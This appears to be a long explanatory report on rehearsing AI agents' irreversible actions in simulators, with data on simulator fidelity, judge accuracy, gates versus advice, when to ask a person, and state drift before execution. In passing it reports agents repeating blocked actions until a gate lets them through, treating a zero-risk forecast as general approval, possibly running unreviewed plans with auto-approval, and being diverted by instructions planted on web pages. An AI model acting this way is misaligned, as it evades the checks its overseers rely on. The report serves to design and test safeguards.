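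The obvious way to measure a rehearsal's fidelity is to send the same request to it and to the real system, then compare the results. Doing this repeatedly with irreversible actions is undesirable, but researchers can record real calls once, on test accounts, and replay them in the simulator. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for personal and workplace apps, including Lark, which combines chats and calendars.

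They built the simulated tools from real behaviour in three steps:

1. People wrote valid calls for each tool and sent them to the real app.
2. A language model altered these calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required value or combining values that contradict each other. The researchers sent these calls to the real app too, because documentation often omits how an app handles errors.
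3. A language model studied the recorded calls and responses, and wrote a Python program that imitates each tool.

The fidelity test used 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 that had succeeded in the real app and 25 that had failed. A simulator that lacks some data, such as a meeting organiser's account, can reject a valid call for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out from each record what the app must have contained before the call, loaded this into the simulator, and replayed the call. They also tested a simulator given only the documentation.

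| Simulator based on | Same outcome as Lark | Accepted a call that Lark rejected | Rejected a call that Lark accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 47 of 50 (94%) | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Documentation only | 29 of 50 (58%) | 8 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

A false pass is a call that the simulator accepts but Lark rejects. Recordings reduced false passes from eight to one, a large improvement, but 25 failed calls are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With one false pass in 25, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

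The 94% was also measured under favourable conditions, because the researchers gave the simulator the right state. A company rehearsing a new action has to supply that state itself and may get it wrong. "Same outcome" means only that both calls succeeded or both failed. The text of the replies matched less closely, scoring 0.74 out of 1 on one word-based similarity measure, compared with 0.21 for the simulator that used only documentation.

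Replay also gets harder when a tool gives different answers to the same call. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that looks up its answers in a store of recorded calls, and 78.9% of the responses it gave to agents were byte-for-byte identical to a real output. But weather and share-price tools return new values over time, so a replay test could mark a correct answer as wrong because it differs from last week's recording. The tester can avoid this by comparing only the parts of an answer that should stay the same.

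The *Firefly* simulator returns an error if a call differs in meaning from everything in its store. This is safer than inventing an answer, but unusual actions go unrehearsed. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a related limit, that logs can't establish the effect of an action nobody took. If a company has never deleted 9,300 accounts at once, its logs can't show whether a simulator predicts that deletion correctly.

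### Checking the state as well as the reply

A tool can report success after deleting the wrong rows, so a fidelity test has to compare the data as well as the reply. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compares both for 400 single tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds.

For each tool call, a language model received the call, the tool's code and the complete data as it stood before the call. It had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the output from running the code. The test covered seven large models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off.

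| Changes that the call makes to the data | Test cases | Cases in which models predicted the data correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Across the 300 calls that changed something, the models predicted the resulting data correctly only 10–23% of the time. They were often much better at predicting the replies. GLM-5, for example, got 82% of the replies right but only 21% of the data. On calls that made three or more changes, four of the models gave the correct reply 50–64% of the time when they got the data wrong.

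In the account clean-up, such a simulator might correctly predict the reply "account deleted" but leave the customer's credit balance in place. An agent that reads only the reply would not learn that the deletion also erases the balance. For calls with five or more changes, many models predicted no change, which is particularly dangerous before a deletion.

The exact-match rule makes some errors look more serious than they are. For example, a program may stamp a record with the current time, which a model can't predict exactly, and a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure. Some groups are also small. Liu and colleagues suggest that the partial recovery at seven changes comes from bulk operations that repeat one simple change, which are easier to predict than several different changes.

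Average scores can hide poor performance on calls that change something. Over all 400 calls, the models scored 32.5–42.3%, but about 25 points came from the 100 calls that changed nothing. A test with a larger share of read-only calls would have given the same simulator a higher score. A company should ask for a score on deletions before it relies on a simulator for them.

The gap between 94% in MCP-Persona and 10–23% in EnvSimBench partly reflects different tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether calls succeeded, while EnvSimBench checked every change to the data. The simulators also differed. Wang and colleagues' language model wrote a program once, while the models in EnvSimBench worked out each result themselves.

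### Errors over several steps

A simulator can get a whole task wrong even if it predicts each step quite accurately. If it predicts each step correctly with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, about a third of 20-step rehearsals would contain at least one error (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), as would about 64% of 50-step rehearsals.

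Whether an early error matters depends on what later steps do with it. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses this for simulators that represent the state as numbers. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and multiplies the error it inherits by at most L. After k steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If L is 0.5, old errors fade and the total error stays below 2ε however long the rehearsal lasts. If L is 1, errors add up to at most 20ε after 20 steps. If L is 1.2, the total error after 20 steps can reach about 187ε.

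Errors in an agent's text-based simulator can affect later steps to very different degrees, though no simple number describes the effect. A wrong delivery date does little harm if no later step uses it. A wrong account balance distorts every later refund from that account, and a wrong customer number sends all the later steps to another person's account.

How often a simulated success also works in reality depends on the environment and the agent. In a science world, the simulators that Li and colleagues trained predicted about 98.6% of single steps correctly, and most successes inside them carried over to the real environment. For some agents, the transfer was worse in a text adventure game. GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside one of the simulators, but the same actions completed only 69% of the tasks in the real game, so 31% of its simulated successes were false passes. Gemini 2.5 Flash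 fell from 100% to 76%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which came from GPT-4o. Weaker agents take actions that rarely appear in those records, so the simulator has little data for predicting the results. When they trained a simulator for the science world on records from four different agents, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded at 81% of its normal rate in the real environment, up from 49%. A company that switches to a different agent should therefore test its simulator again, even if the live system hasn't changed.

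Other people's actions make long predictions harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* includes tests on Diplomacy, a board game in which several players move at the same time. After five steps in which each prediction built on the last, most models almost never had the whole board exactly right. A busy database is hard to predict for the same reason, because customers keep changing it while the agent works.

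### What a pass is worth

The chance that an approved plan is wrong depends on how accurate the rehearsal is and how often the agent proposes wrong plans. Gecko's judge, for example, approved 91.3% of the correct plans and rejected 87.5% of the failed ones.

Take 1,000 plans, of which 100 are wrong:

- Of the 100 wrong plans, the judge stops 87.5 and passes 12.5.
- Of the 900 correct plans, it passes about 822 and stops about 78.
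- About 834 plans pass in total, and 12.5 of them are wrong, which is 1.5%.
- About 166 plans stop in total, and 78 of them were fine, which is 47%.

The same calculation gives very different results for a weaker or more reliable agent. GPT-4o gets about 390 in every 1,000 plans wrong on the test Zhang and colleagues used.

| Wrong plans per 1,000 | Wrong plans that pass | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of stops that are false alarms |
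|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 49 | 8.0% | 13% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 1.5% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.14% | 91% |

A correct plan is 0.913/0.125 ≈ 7.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass makes the odds that a plan is correct 7.3 times higher, whatever they were before. If 100 of 1,000 plans are wrong, a pass raises the odds from 9:1 to about 66:1. The company can't learn the starting odds from the rehearsal, so it needs a record of how often the agent's plans turn out to be wrong.

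There are many false alarms because most plans are correct. If 1% of plans are wrong, then in every 1,000 plans the judge stops fewer than 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 86 correct ones. An agent that proposes 10,000 irreversible actions a month would have about 860 stopped needlessly. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take 43 hours a month, and 12 or 13 wrong actions would still get past the judge.

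Zhang and colleagues counted a plan as wrong if it failed a benchmark task, but such a failure may do no harm. The two rates would also differ with another agent or another company's tools. A company can reuse the formula, but it needs to measure both rates on its own plans.

These calculations also assume that each plan goes through the rehearsal once. Suppose an agent keeps submitting wrong plans, and the judge has an independent 12.5% chance of missing each one. With three retries, the probability that at least one of the four plans gets through is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%. In practice the agent often uses the feedback to correct its plan, which makes this less likely.

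But searching through many plans can also lead the agent to plans that rely on the simulator's mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that give high scores to plans that would never work in reality, because the model wrongly predicts success. If a simulator leaves out cancellation fees, for instance, an agent looking for the cheapest way to move a booking will tend to choose a plan that involves cancelling it.

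### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company checks 100 approved actions and finds that all of them worked. It can't conclude that the rehearsal never approves a bad action, but it can put a limit on how often this happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

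(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n runs without a failure less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% (the rule gives 15%) |
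| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule of three doesn't work for very small samples, which need the exact formula. For two clean trials, such as the two Mars drives that NASA's engineers rehearsed in a digital twin, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 78%.

What counts as a trial depends on the question. The company counts approved actions to find out how often they go wrong, but it has to count harmful actions to find out how often the rehearsal misses one. To claim that the rehearsal misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, the company needs to test it on about 300 harmful plans and have it catch them all. Passing thousands of harmless plans adds nothing to that evidence.

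A careful agent may not produce 300 harmful plans in years of work. The company can write some itself, for example by removing a condition from a deletion query or doubling a refund, and check whether the rehearsal stops them. This test is useful but covers only mistakes that somebody thought of.

### Why both calculations flatter the rehearsal

Rehearsals miss a larger share of unusual mistakes than ordinary ones, because simulators learn from common cases and engineers build copies with typical data. The calculation with Gecko's rates leaves this out and treats all wrong plans as equally easy to catch. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong plans contain ordinary mistakes, such as a missing value, and the rehearsal catches 95% of them. The other 10 depend on something unusual in the live system, such as blank login dates, and it catches only 20% of those. It then misses 4.5 ordinary mistakes and 8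 unusual ones. The total is still 12.5 and the average detection rate is still 87.5%, but most of the wrong plans that get through are now unusual ones.

This matters because people and ordinary software checks are likely to stop common mistakes anyway. If the unusual mistakes also do more damage, the damage that gets through can be much larger than one would expect from the 1.5%. A company should therefore report detection rates by type of action, and give the most attention to actions that delete data, move money or change many records at once.

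The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet later. Repeating one rehearsal doesn't satisfy this assumption. The faulty clean-up query works every time in the staging database, where all 500 invented customers have a login date. After 300 successful runs, the rule would seem to limit the failure rate to 1%, but those runs amount to a single trial, and the query is certain to delete the wrong accounts in the live system.

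Repeating a rehearsal helps with things that vary from run to run, such as the timing of requests or the wording of a language model's answer, but it can't reveal a fact that every rehearsal leaves out. A simulator that lacks the rule against refunds to closed accounts will approve such a refund every time. Using several simulators helps only if they have different sources of information, since two models given the same incomplete documentation will probably make the same mistake.

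Checking an assumption behind the rehearsal is usually more useful than another run. In the account clean-up, one query counting the blank login dates in the live database would find the mistake that 300 staging runs missed.

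## From result to decision: advice, gates and asking a person

Even an accurate rehearsal prevents harm only if its result changes what happens next. The result can be advice, which the agent may ignore, or it can control a gate that the agent has to obey.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* illustrates the difference between advice and gates with an agent about to publish a report whose draft still contains personal details. With advice, the agent can publish the draft despite a forecast that it would expose those details, or publish without requesting a forecast. With a gate, the harness always checks the draft, refuses to publish it, and returns the reason.

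A check that only advises the agent relies on the same judgement that produced the faulty action. A gate avoids this problem, but the agent can't overrule its false alarms, so a company that uses one also needs a person who can overrule them.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around agents, describes three common ways to involve a person. The person can approve each consequential action beforehand, review the result afterwards, or step in only when a warning sign appears. Reviewing afterwards works for a deletion that is still pending in a transaction, but not for an email that has been sent.

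### When asking is worth the cost

Asking a person about every action is expensive, and asking about none is dangerous. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for choosing. Applied to a rehearsal that has passed, it says to ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the approved action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose p is 1.5%, the share of passing plans that were wrong in the earlier calculation with Gecko's judge, and a review costs €50 in staff time and delay.

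- If a mistake would cost €1,000, the expected loss is €15, so the agent should go ahead.
- If a mistake would cost €100,000, the expected loss is €1,500, so it should ask.

The two options cost the same when the loss is about €3,300. The loss can exceed that when one action affects many records. If wrongly deleting one account costs the company €12, wrongly deleting 8,100 costs about €97,000.

The same rule shows what the rehearsal is worth. Take 1,000 plans, 100 of them wrong, and assume that the reviewer catches every mistake and the rehearsal itself costs nothing:

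| Loss per wrong action | Never rehearse or ask | Ask about every plan | Rehearse, and ask only about plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 | about €21,000 |
| €100,000 | €10 million | €50,000 | about €1.26 million |

For the cheaper mistakes, the rehearsal saves money because a person has to review only 166 plans. For the expensive ones, a person should review every plan, and the rehearsal should give that person better information.

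Reviewers make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the rule to account for this when an agent can hand its task to a more reliable senior. Ignoring the cost of the agent's remaining work, it should ask when its own chance of being right is below q − c/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right. If asking costs €50, the loss is €100,000 and the reviewer is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 98.95%, so an agent with a 98.5% chance should still ask. If the reviewer is also right only 98.5% of the time, asking costs €50 and gains nothing. The same is true when a reviewer approves everything without reading it.

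*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter rule. The agent asks a person whenever its confidence is too low, the action exceeds a spending limit, or the action is irreversible, however confident it is. This interrupts people more often, but for irreversible actions it doesn't depend on p, which is hard to estimate. At a loss of €100,000, p would have to be below 0.05% for the agent to act without asking. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 6,000 approved actions without a failure. The cost rule suits frequent, small actions with a long record, such as refunds under €100, but always asking is safer for rare, large ones.

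### Models put the threshold in very different places

A company could tell the agent to ask a person when the risk justifies it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models handle that choice. The models predicted outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. Each case came with a hint about how accurate such predictions usually are.

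The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model would usually hand a case over even when the hint made the prediction look nearly certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

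Some models chose better when the prompt stated the penalties. A wrong answer was penalized four times as heavily as asking, so the correct policy was to ask when accuracy was below 75%. Stating this raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model improved only when it had both the stated penalties and time to reason, from 62% to 79%.

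After the researchers trained that Qwen model to write out the calculation, it chose correctly in practically every case. But without the hint about accuracy, it made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught it to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. A line of code in the harness can do that without training, but it still needs a trustworthy p, which is harder to obtain.

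### An exact copy that didn't help

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on nine models that could process images, and gave them a perfect simulator. Before each move, an agent could try an action in a clone of the current environment and see exactly what would happen. If this advice did not help, low fidelity could not be the reason. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, navigating through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a bad push can be impossible to undo.

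| Model | Tasks in which it used the clone | Success without the clone | Success with the clone available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
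| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Five of the nine models used the clone in fewer than 28% of tasks. Six did worse on average when it was available, and two did slightly better. Llama 4 Maverick used it almost always, and its performance fell the most. Instructing the models to simulate every action first lowered average success further in all four kinds of task.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the failures. The agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without moving. They also tended to simulate only the action they already preferred, which can confirm a bad idea without revealing a better one. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidates and comparing them.

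Part of the loss may come from the set-up. In the paper's description, each simulated move uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. The models are also old now, and none came from Anthropic or Google. GPT-5, the strongest of them, gained most on the frozen lake (77% to 89%) and in Sokoban (6% to 14%), where a wrong move can ruin the whole attempt. Still, the result shows that an accurate forecast isn't enough if the agent has no good method for using it.

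### Advice and gates on the same tasks

If agents use advice badly, a gate might work better. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested four models with no forecast, with a forecast as optional advice, and with a gate that blocked actions forecast to be too risky. By default, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster.

In one of the two environments, agents handled office work such as filing reports, under rules about which tools and records they could use. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to those rules, and the completion score measures how much of the task it achieved. Both run from 0 to 100.

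| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

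The gate raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points but lowered task completion for three of them. Advice lowered the safety scores of two agents. The agents asked for advice in only 25–47% of these tasks. When they did, they nearly always changed their next action, but they corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the relevant cases.

The other environment simulates household chores with hazards, such as cleaning an electric fan that is still running. Here the figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed and the percentage it completed with every safety check confirmed.

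| Agent | Safely completed: no forecast | Safely completed: advice | Safely completed: gate | Completed: no forecast | Completed: advice | Completed: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

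Only Gemini clearly benefited from the gate. Small differences in this table mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household tasks, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The forecasts can't have caused the drop, so it probably reflects ordinary variation between runs.

The gate also used about 850,000 tokens per office task, 6.3 times as many as an agent without forecasts, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks. The extra tokens come from the forecasts, the rules and history repeated in each request, and the agent's revisions.

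### Forecasts that miss risks, and gates that work without them

The researchers then checked the forecasts against recorded runs. They asked seven models whether an action up to six steps ahead would break a rule. Overall accuracy often looked good because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a forecaster catches 10 of them without raising any false alarms, it is 96% accurate but has missed 80% of the risks. *Recall*, the share of risks that a forecaster catches, was low for many models and often dropped beyond the next action. Forecasting further ahead is harder than judging a single action because the forecaster also has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. But the low recall matters because delayed harm is a main reason for forecasting.

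To find out whether the content of the forecasts made the agents safer, the researchers tampered with it. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks:

| What the agent and gate received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A forecast with its verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
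| The result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text didn't reduce the safety score. The gate still had the underlying verdict of risky or safe, so it could block the same kinds of action. But the agent completed less because it no longer had the information it needed to find an acceptable alternative. Gemini lost points on both safety and completion, so the explanation evidently helped some agents act safely too.

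When the forecast was reversed, the gate blocked the actions that the forecaster considered safe, and the agent got the best safety score in the table while completing almost nothing. With the same reversal, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does very little will break few rules, so a company judging a gate has to count the legitimate work it prevents as well as its safety record.

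Running each proposed action in a sandbox didn't eliminate violations either. It raised Gemini's safety score to 82.4, ten points above the gate with forecasts, and completion rose slightly too. For Qwen and GLM, it was no safer than a forecast. The sandbox tested one action at a time, from the current state and with the safety checks available there, so it couldn't stop the agent from doing something different later or detect a breach for which it had no check.

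Some agents also took a forecast of no risk as permission to proceed. One agent asked for a forecast before submitting a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero, with a note that the report contained no personal data, and the agent filed it. The benchmark still recorded a violation of a rule about access to a related case. A result that listed what had been checked would have been harder to mistake for general approval.

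In another run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off first. The strip had no switch that the agent could use, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster rated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. If an agent repeats a blocked action and nothing relevant has changed, the gate should send the action to a person instead of running the same forecaster again.

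### Why SafePred did better

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a gate of this kind. The system turns written safety policies into a list of rules. Before an agent acts on a computer screen, a language model predicts the immediate change and the longer-term effect on the task, and identifies any rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises the action and its plan for the rest of the task.

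Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a different model, as the forecaster:

| Test set | Tasks without a violation: unguarded | With SafePred | Tasks completed: unguarded | With SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (desktop tasks) | 87.0% | 99.0% | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP (websites with planted instructions) | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |

Both studies found that a gate made agents safer on digital tasks. They disagree about its effect on task completion, probably in large part because the tasks differ. In WASP, attackers plant instructions on web pages to divert the agent from its task. An agent that ignores them is safer and also more likely to finish. In the office tasks, the rules limit which tools and records the agent may use, so a warning can rule out the easiest way to finish.

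The advice that SafePred gives after blocking an action also matters. On tasks with delayed risks, the agent stayed fully compliant without guidance on the action, but completed only 15.9% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for an unguarded agent. Without guidance on the plan, its compliance fell to 93.2%, the same as the unguarded agent's, and it completed 20.5% of tasks. The other study's description of its gate includes feedback on each blocked action but no revision of the whole plan.

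A separate forecaster alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. In the less favourable study, pairing Qwen with other models as forecasters again raised safety by 3 to 4 points and lowered completion by 1 to 3. The forecaster's quality still matters. With smaller, untrained forecasters, SafePred's completion rate was 19–24%, about the same as without a guard, partly because these models mistook reasonable exploration for risk.

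SafePred used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long, so its overhead relative to its baseline was also lower. Its results come from its designers, who tested it on an old agent with a lot of room to improve. Language models judged compliance, and on OS-Harm they also judged completion. A company considering such a gate should expect fewer violations but use its own tasks to measure the effect on completed work.

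### Rehearse the steps that change something first

Rehearsing every step is hard to justify when it takes six times the tokens. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for starting with the steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. These made up only 14–18% of an agent's steps in simulated airline and shop service.

For each run, the researchers counted the state-changing steps and the other steps, then compared both counts with those of a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional difference in state-changing steps cut the odds of success by 96%, while each difference in other steps cut them by 19%. An agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time would succeed about 14% of the time after one difference in state-changing steps, and about 76% after one difference in other steps. The other models and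 the shop tasks showed the same pattern, with cuts of 55–96% for state-changing steps.

Part of this pattern arises because the benchmark scores a task largely by the final state of the data. A wrong change also often results from an earlier misreading. The case for checking at the point of change is just as strong, because that is the last moment when either kind of mistake is harmless.

Before a state-changing step, the SABER safeguard reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the user to confirm the action. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the open model Qwen3-Thinking completed 58.0% without help, 68.0% with the reminder, 68.7% with the confirmation, and 78.7% with both. On shop tasks, each measure alone raised completion from 66.9% to about 81%, but the combination reached only 77.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with SABER on the corrected shop tasks. The users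 were simulated, and a real customer might confirm without reading. SABER doesn't rehearse actions, so these results support checking state-changing steps but don't show that rehearsing them would bring the same gains.

Among steps that change state, those that could cause the largest and least reversible losses should have priority for rehearsal. Steps that only read data can still expose private records, but access permissions protect against that better than a rehearsal does.

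### What the person should see

SABER shows the user a plain-language summary of the action, its preconditions and its intended effects. This is much better than showing a raw database query, but in the account clean-up the summary would read "delete accounts that have been inactive for two years", and a manager would have no reason to reject it. The manager can see the mistake only if the intended effect appears next to the effect observed in the rehearsal.

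| The request should show | In the account clean-up |
|---|---|
| The action and its purpose | Permanently delete accounts inactive for two years |
| The expected and the rehearsed result | Expected about 1,200 accounts; the rehearsal deleted 9,300 |
| The likely reason for any difference | 8,100 of them have no login date; ten examples, with a link to the full list |
| Side effects | 7,600 credit balances disappear with the accounts |
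| What the rehearsal covered | The deletion, in a transaction on the live database at 14:05, then rolled back; not the storage volume, refunds or emails |
| What nobody can undo | The company can restore the rows from an archive, but can't recall refunds or emails |
| The choices | Leave out accounts without a date, delete all 9,300, or stop |

A program should fill in the request's counts, times and lists directly from the rehearsal, because an agent writing the request alone can leave out a fact it overlooked. Requests should also avoid a bare risk score, because a reviewer can misread a zero just as the agent with the compliance report did. Reviewers need to see the expected and actual numbers, not just "low risk", to be able to disagree with the agent's interpretation.

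The approval should apply only to the action that the person saw. SABER does not check the agent's next action after the user replies. This prevents endless rounds of confirmation, but it would let the agent run a different query from the approved one. A gate can prevent this by accepting only the approved query, as the deletion tool for the storage volume accepts only a stored plan. If the agent changes the query, for example by excluding the blank dates, it may need a new rehearsal and a new approval.

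Reviewers aren't always available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that the agent pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume after approval. The gate should stay closed while the agent waits, and a missing reply shouldn't count as approval.

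## Changes between the rehearsal and the real run

The live system keeps changing while an action awaits human approval. A more accurate simulation doesn't solve this, because even a perfect rehearsal shows only what the action would have done when it was rehearsed. The real run has to be tied to the state that the agent rehearsed.

### A customer logs in before the deletion

Suppose the agent has corrected its query and rehearses it on Monday afternoon. The query returns 1,200 accounts, all inactive for two years. Overnight, two of those customers log in, and three other accounts pass the two-year mark. A manager approves the deletion on Tuesday morning.

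If the agent runs the query again, it spares the two customers but deletes three accounts that the manager never saw. If it deletes everything on the approved list, it deletes two active customers. Combining the list with a fixed date avoids both mistakes:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM approved_list)
  AND last_login < '2024-10-05 14:05';   -- DELETE 1198
```

The database checks each account's last login date as it deletes the row, so a login even a second earlier protects the account. The harness should accept a deletion that covers only some of the approved accounts, but cancel the transaction if it includes any account not on the approved list. If the harness required an exact match, two harmless logins would cancel the whole deletion.

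A long wait makes such changes likely. If each of the 1,200 customers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of logging in on a given day, the chance that at least one logs in within a day is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The chance within one minute is below 0.1%.

Security researchers call this gap *time-of-check to time-of-use*. An attacker can exploit it by, for example, swapping a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents for it on 66 tasks. Rewording the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing the check and the action into one tool together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. Browser agents have the same weakness, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study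 that found the weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

### Actions that fail if the state has changed

Before Terraform applies a saved plan, it checks whether the plan is still current. Each new version of Terraform's record of the infrastructure has a higher serial number than the last, according to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. The plan file contains the serial number of the version it started from, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest version has a different number.

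This check covers Terraform's own record, not the real objects. It can reject a plan for a trivial reason, such as a change to the record that didn't touch any server. It can also accept an outdated plan. If a colleague enlarges a disk by hand after the agent has made its plan, the record and its number stay the same. In *Running Terraform in automation*, HashiCorp therefore advises making all infrastructure changes through the automated process and approving plans promptly.

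HashiCorp also recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, because applying one invalidates any others made from the same state. An agent can easily bypass these safeguards by accident if it shows a person a plan and then runs the apply command with automatic approval, because Terraform then creates and applies a new plan that nobody has reviewed. If Terraform refuses a stale plan, the agent should make a fresh one and show the reviewer how it differs from the old one. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, suggests saving both plans as text and comparing them line by line.

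Kubernetes lets the caller attach conditions to a delete request. Kubernetes' *Preconditions* lists two: the object's version, which changes whenever the stored object changes, and its unique identifier. The identifier belongs to only one object, so checking it protects a new volume claim that has the same name as the old one. If a condition doesn't hold, the server returns a "409 Conflict" error and deletes nothing, according to Broadcom's *KubernetesKindEvictionSpecDeleteOptionsPreconditions*.

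The agent can then ask for all changes since the version it previewed, but clusters with the usual storage system, etcd 3, keep that history for only five minutes by default. After that, the agent has to read the object again.

A precondition detects changes only to the object it names. The version of the old storage volume's claim doesn't change if a colleague schedules a new billing job that needs the volume, or if a program writes new invoices to the volume. The agent therefore has to repeat its search for users and recent files just before the deletion.

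### Retrying without acting twice

An agent can also cause drift itself, for example when a refund goes through but the provider's reply gets lost. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a time-out alone doesn't prove that an operation failed.

Many payment services prevent duplicate refunds with an *idempotency key*, a unique label for one intended action. The harness creates the key, saves it, and sends it with every attempt to make that refund. If the provider has already processed the key, it returns the earlier result without paying again. An agent that creates a new key for each retry can still pay twice. Without such keys, the agent should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

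### A trade with a minimum price

The state of a blockchain exchange nearly always changes between rehearsal and action. Such an exchange, Uniswap for example, is a program that runs on a ledger that many computers keep jointly. An agent can simulate a trade exactly on the current state, but other people's trades may go through before the network processes the real one.

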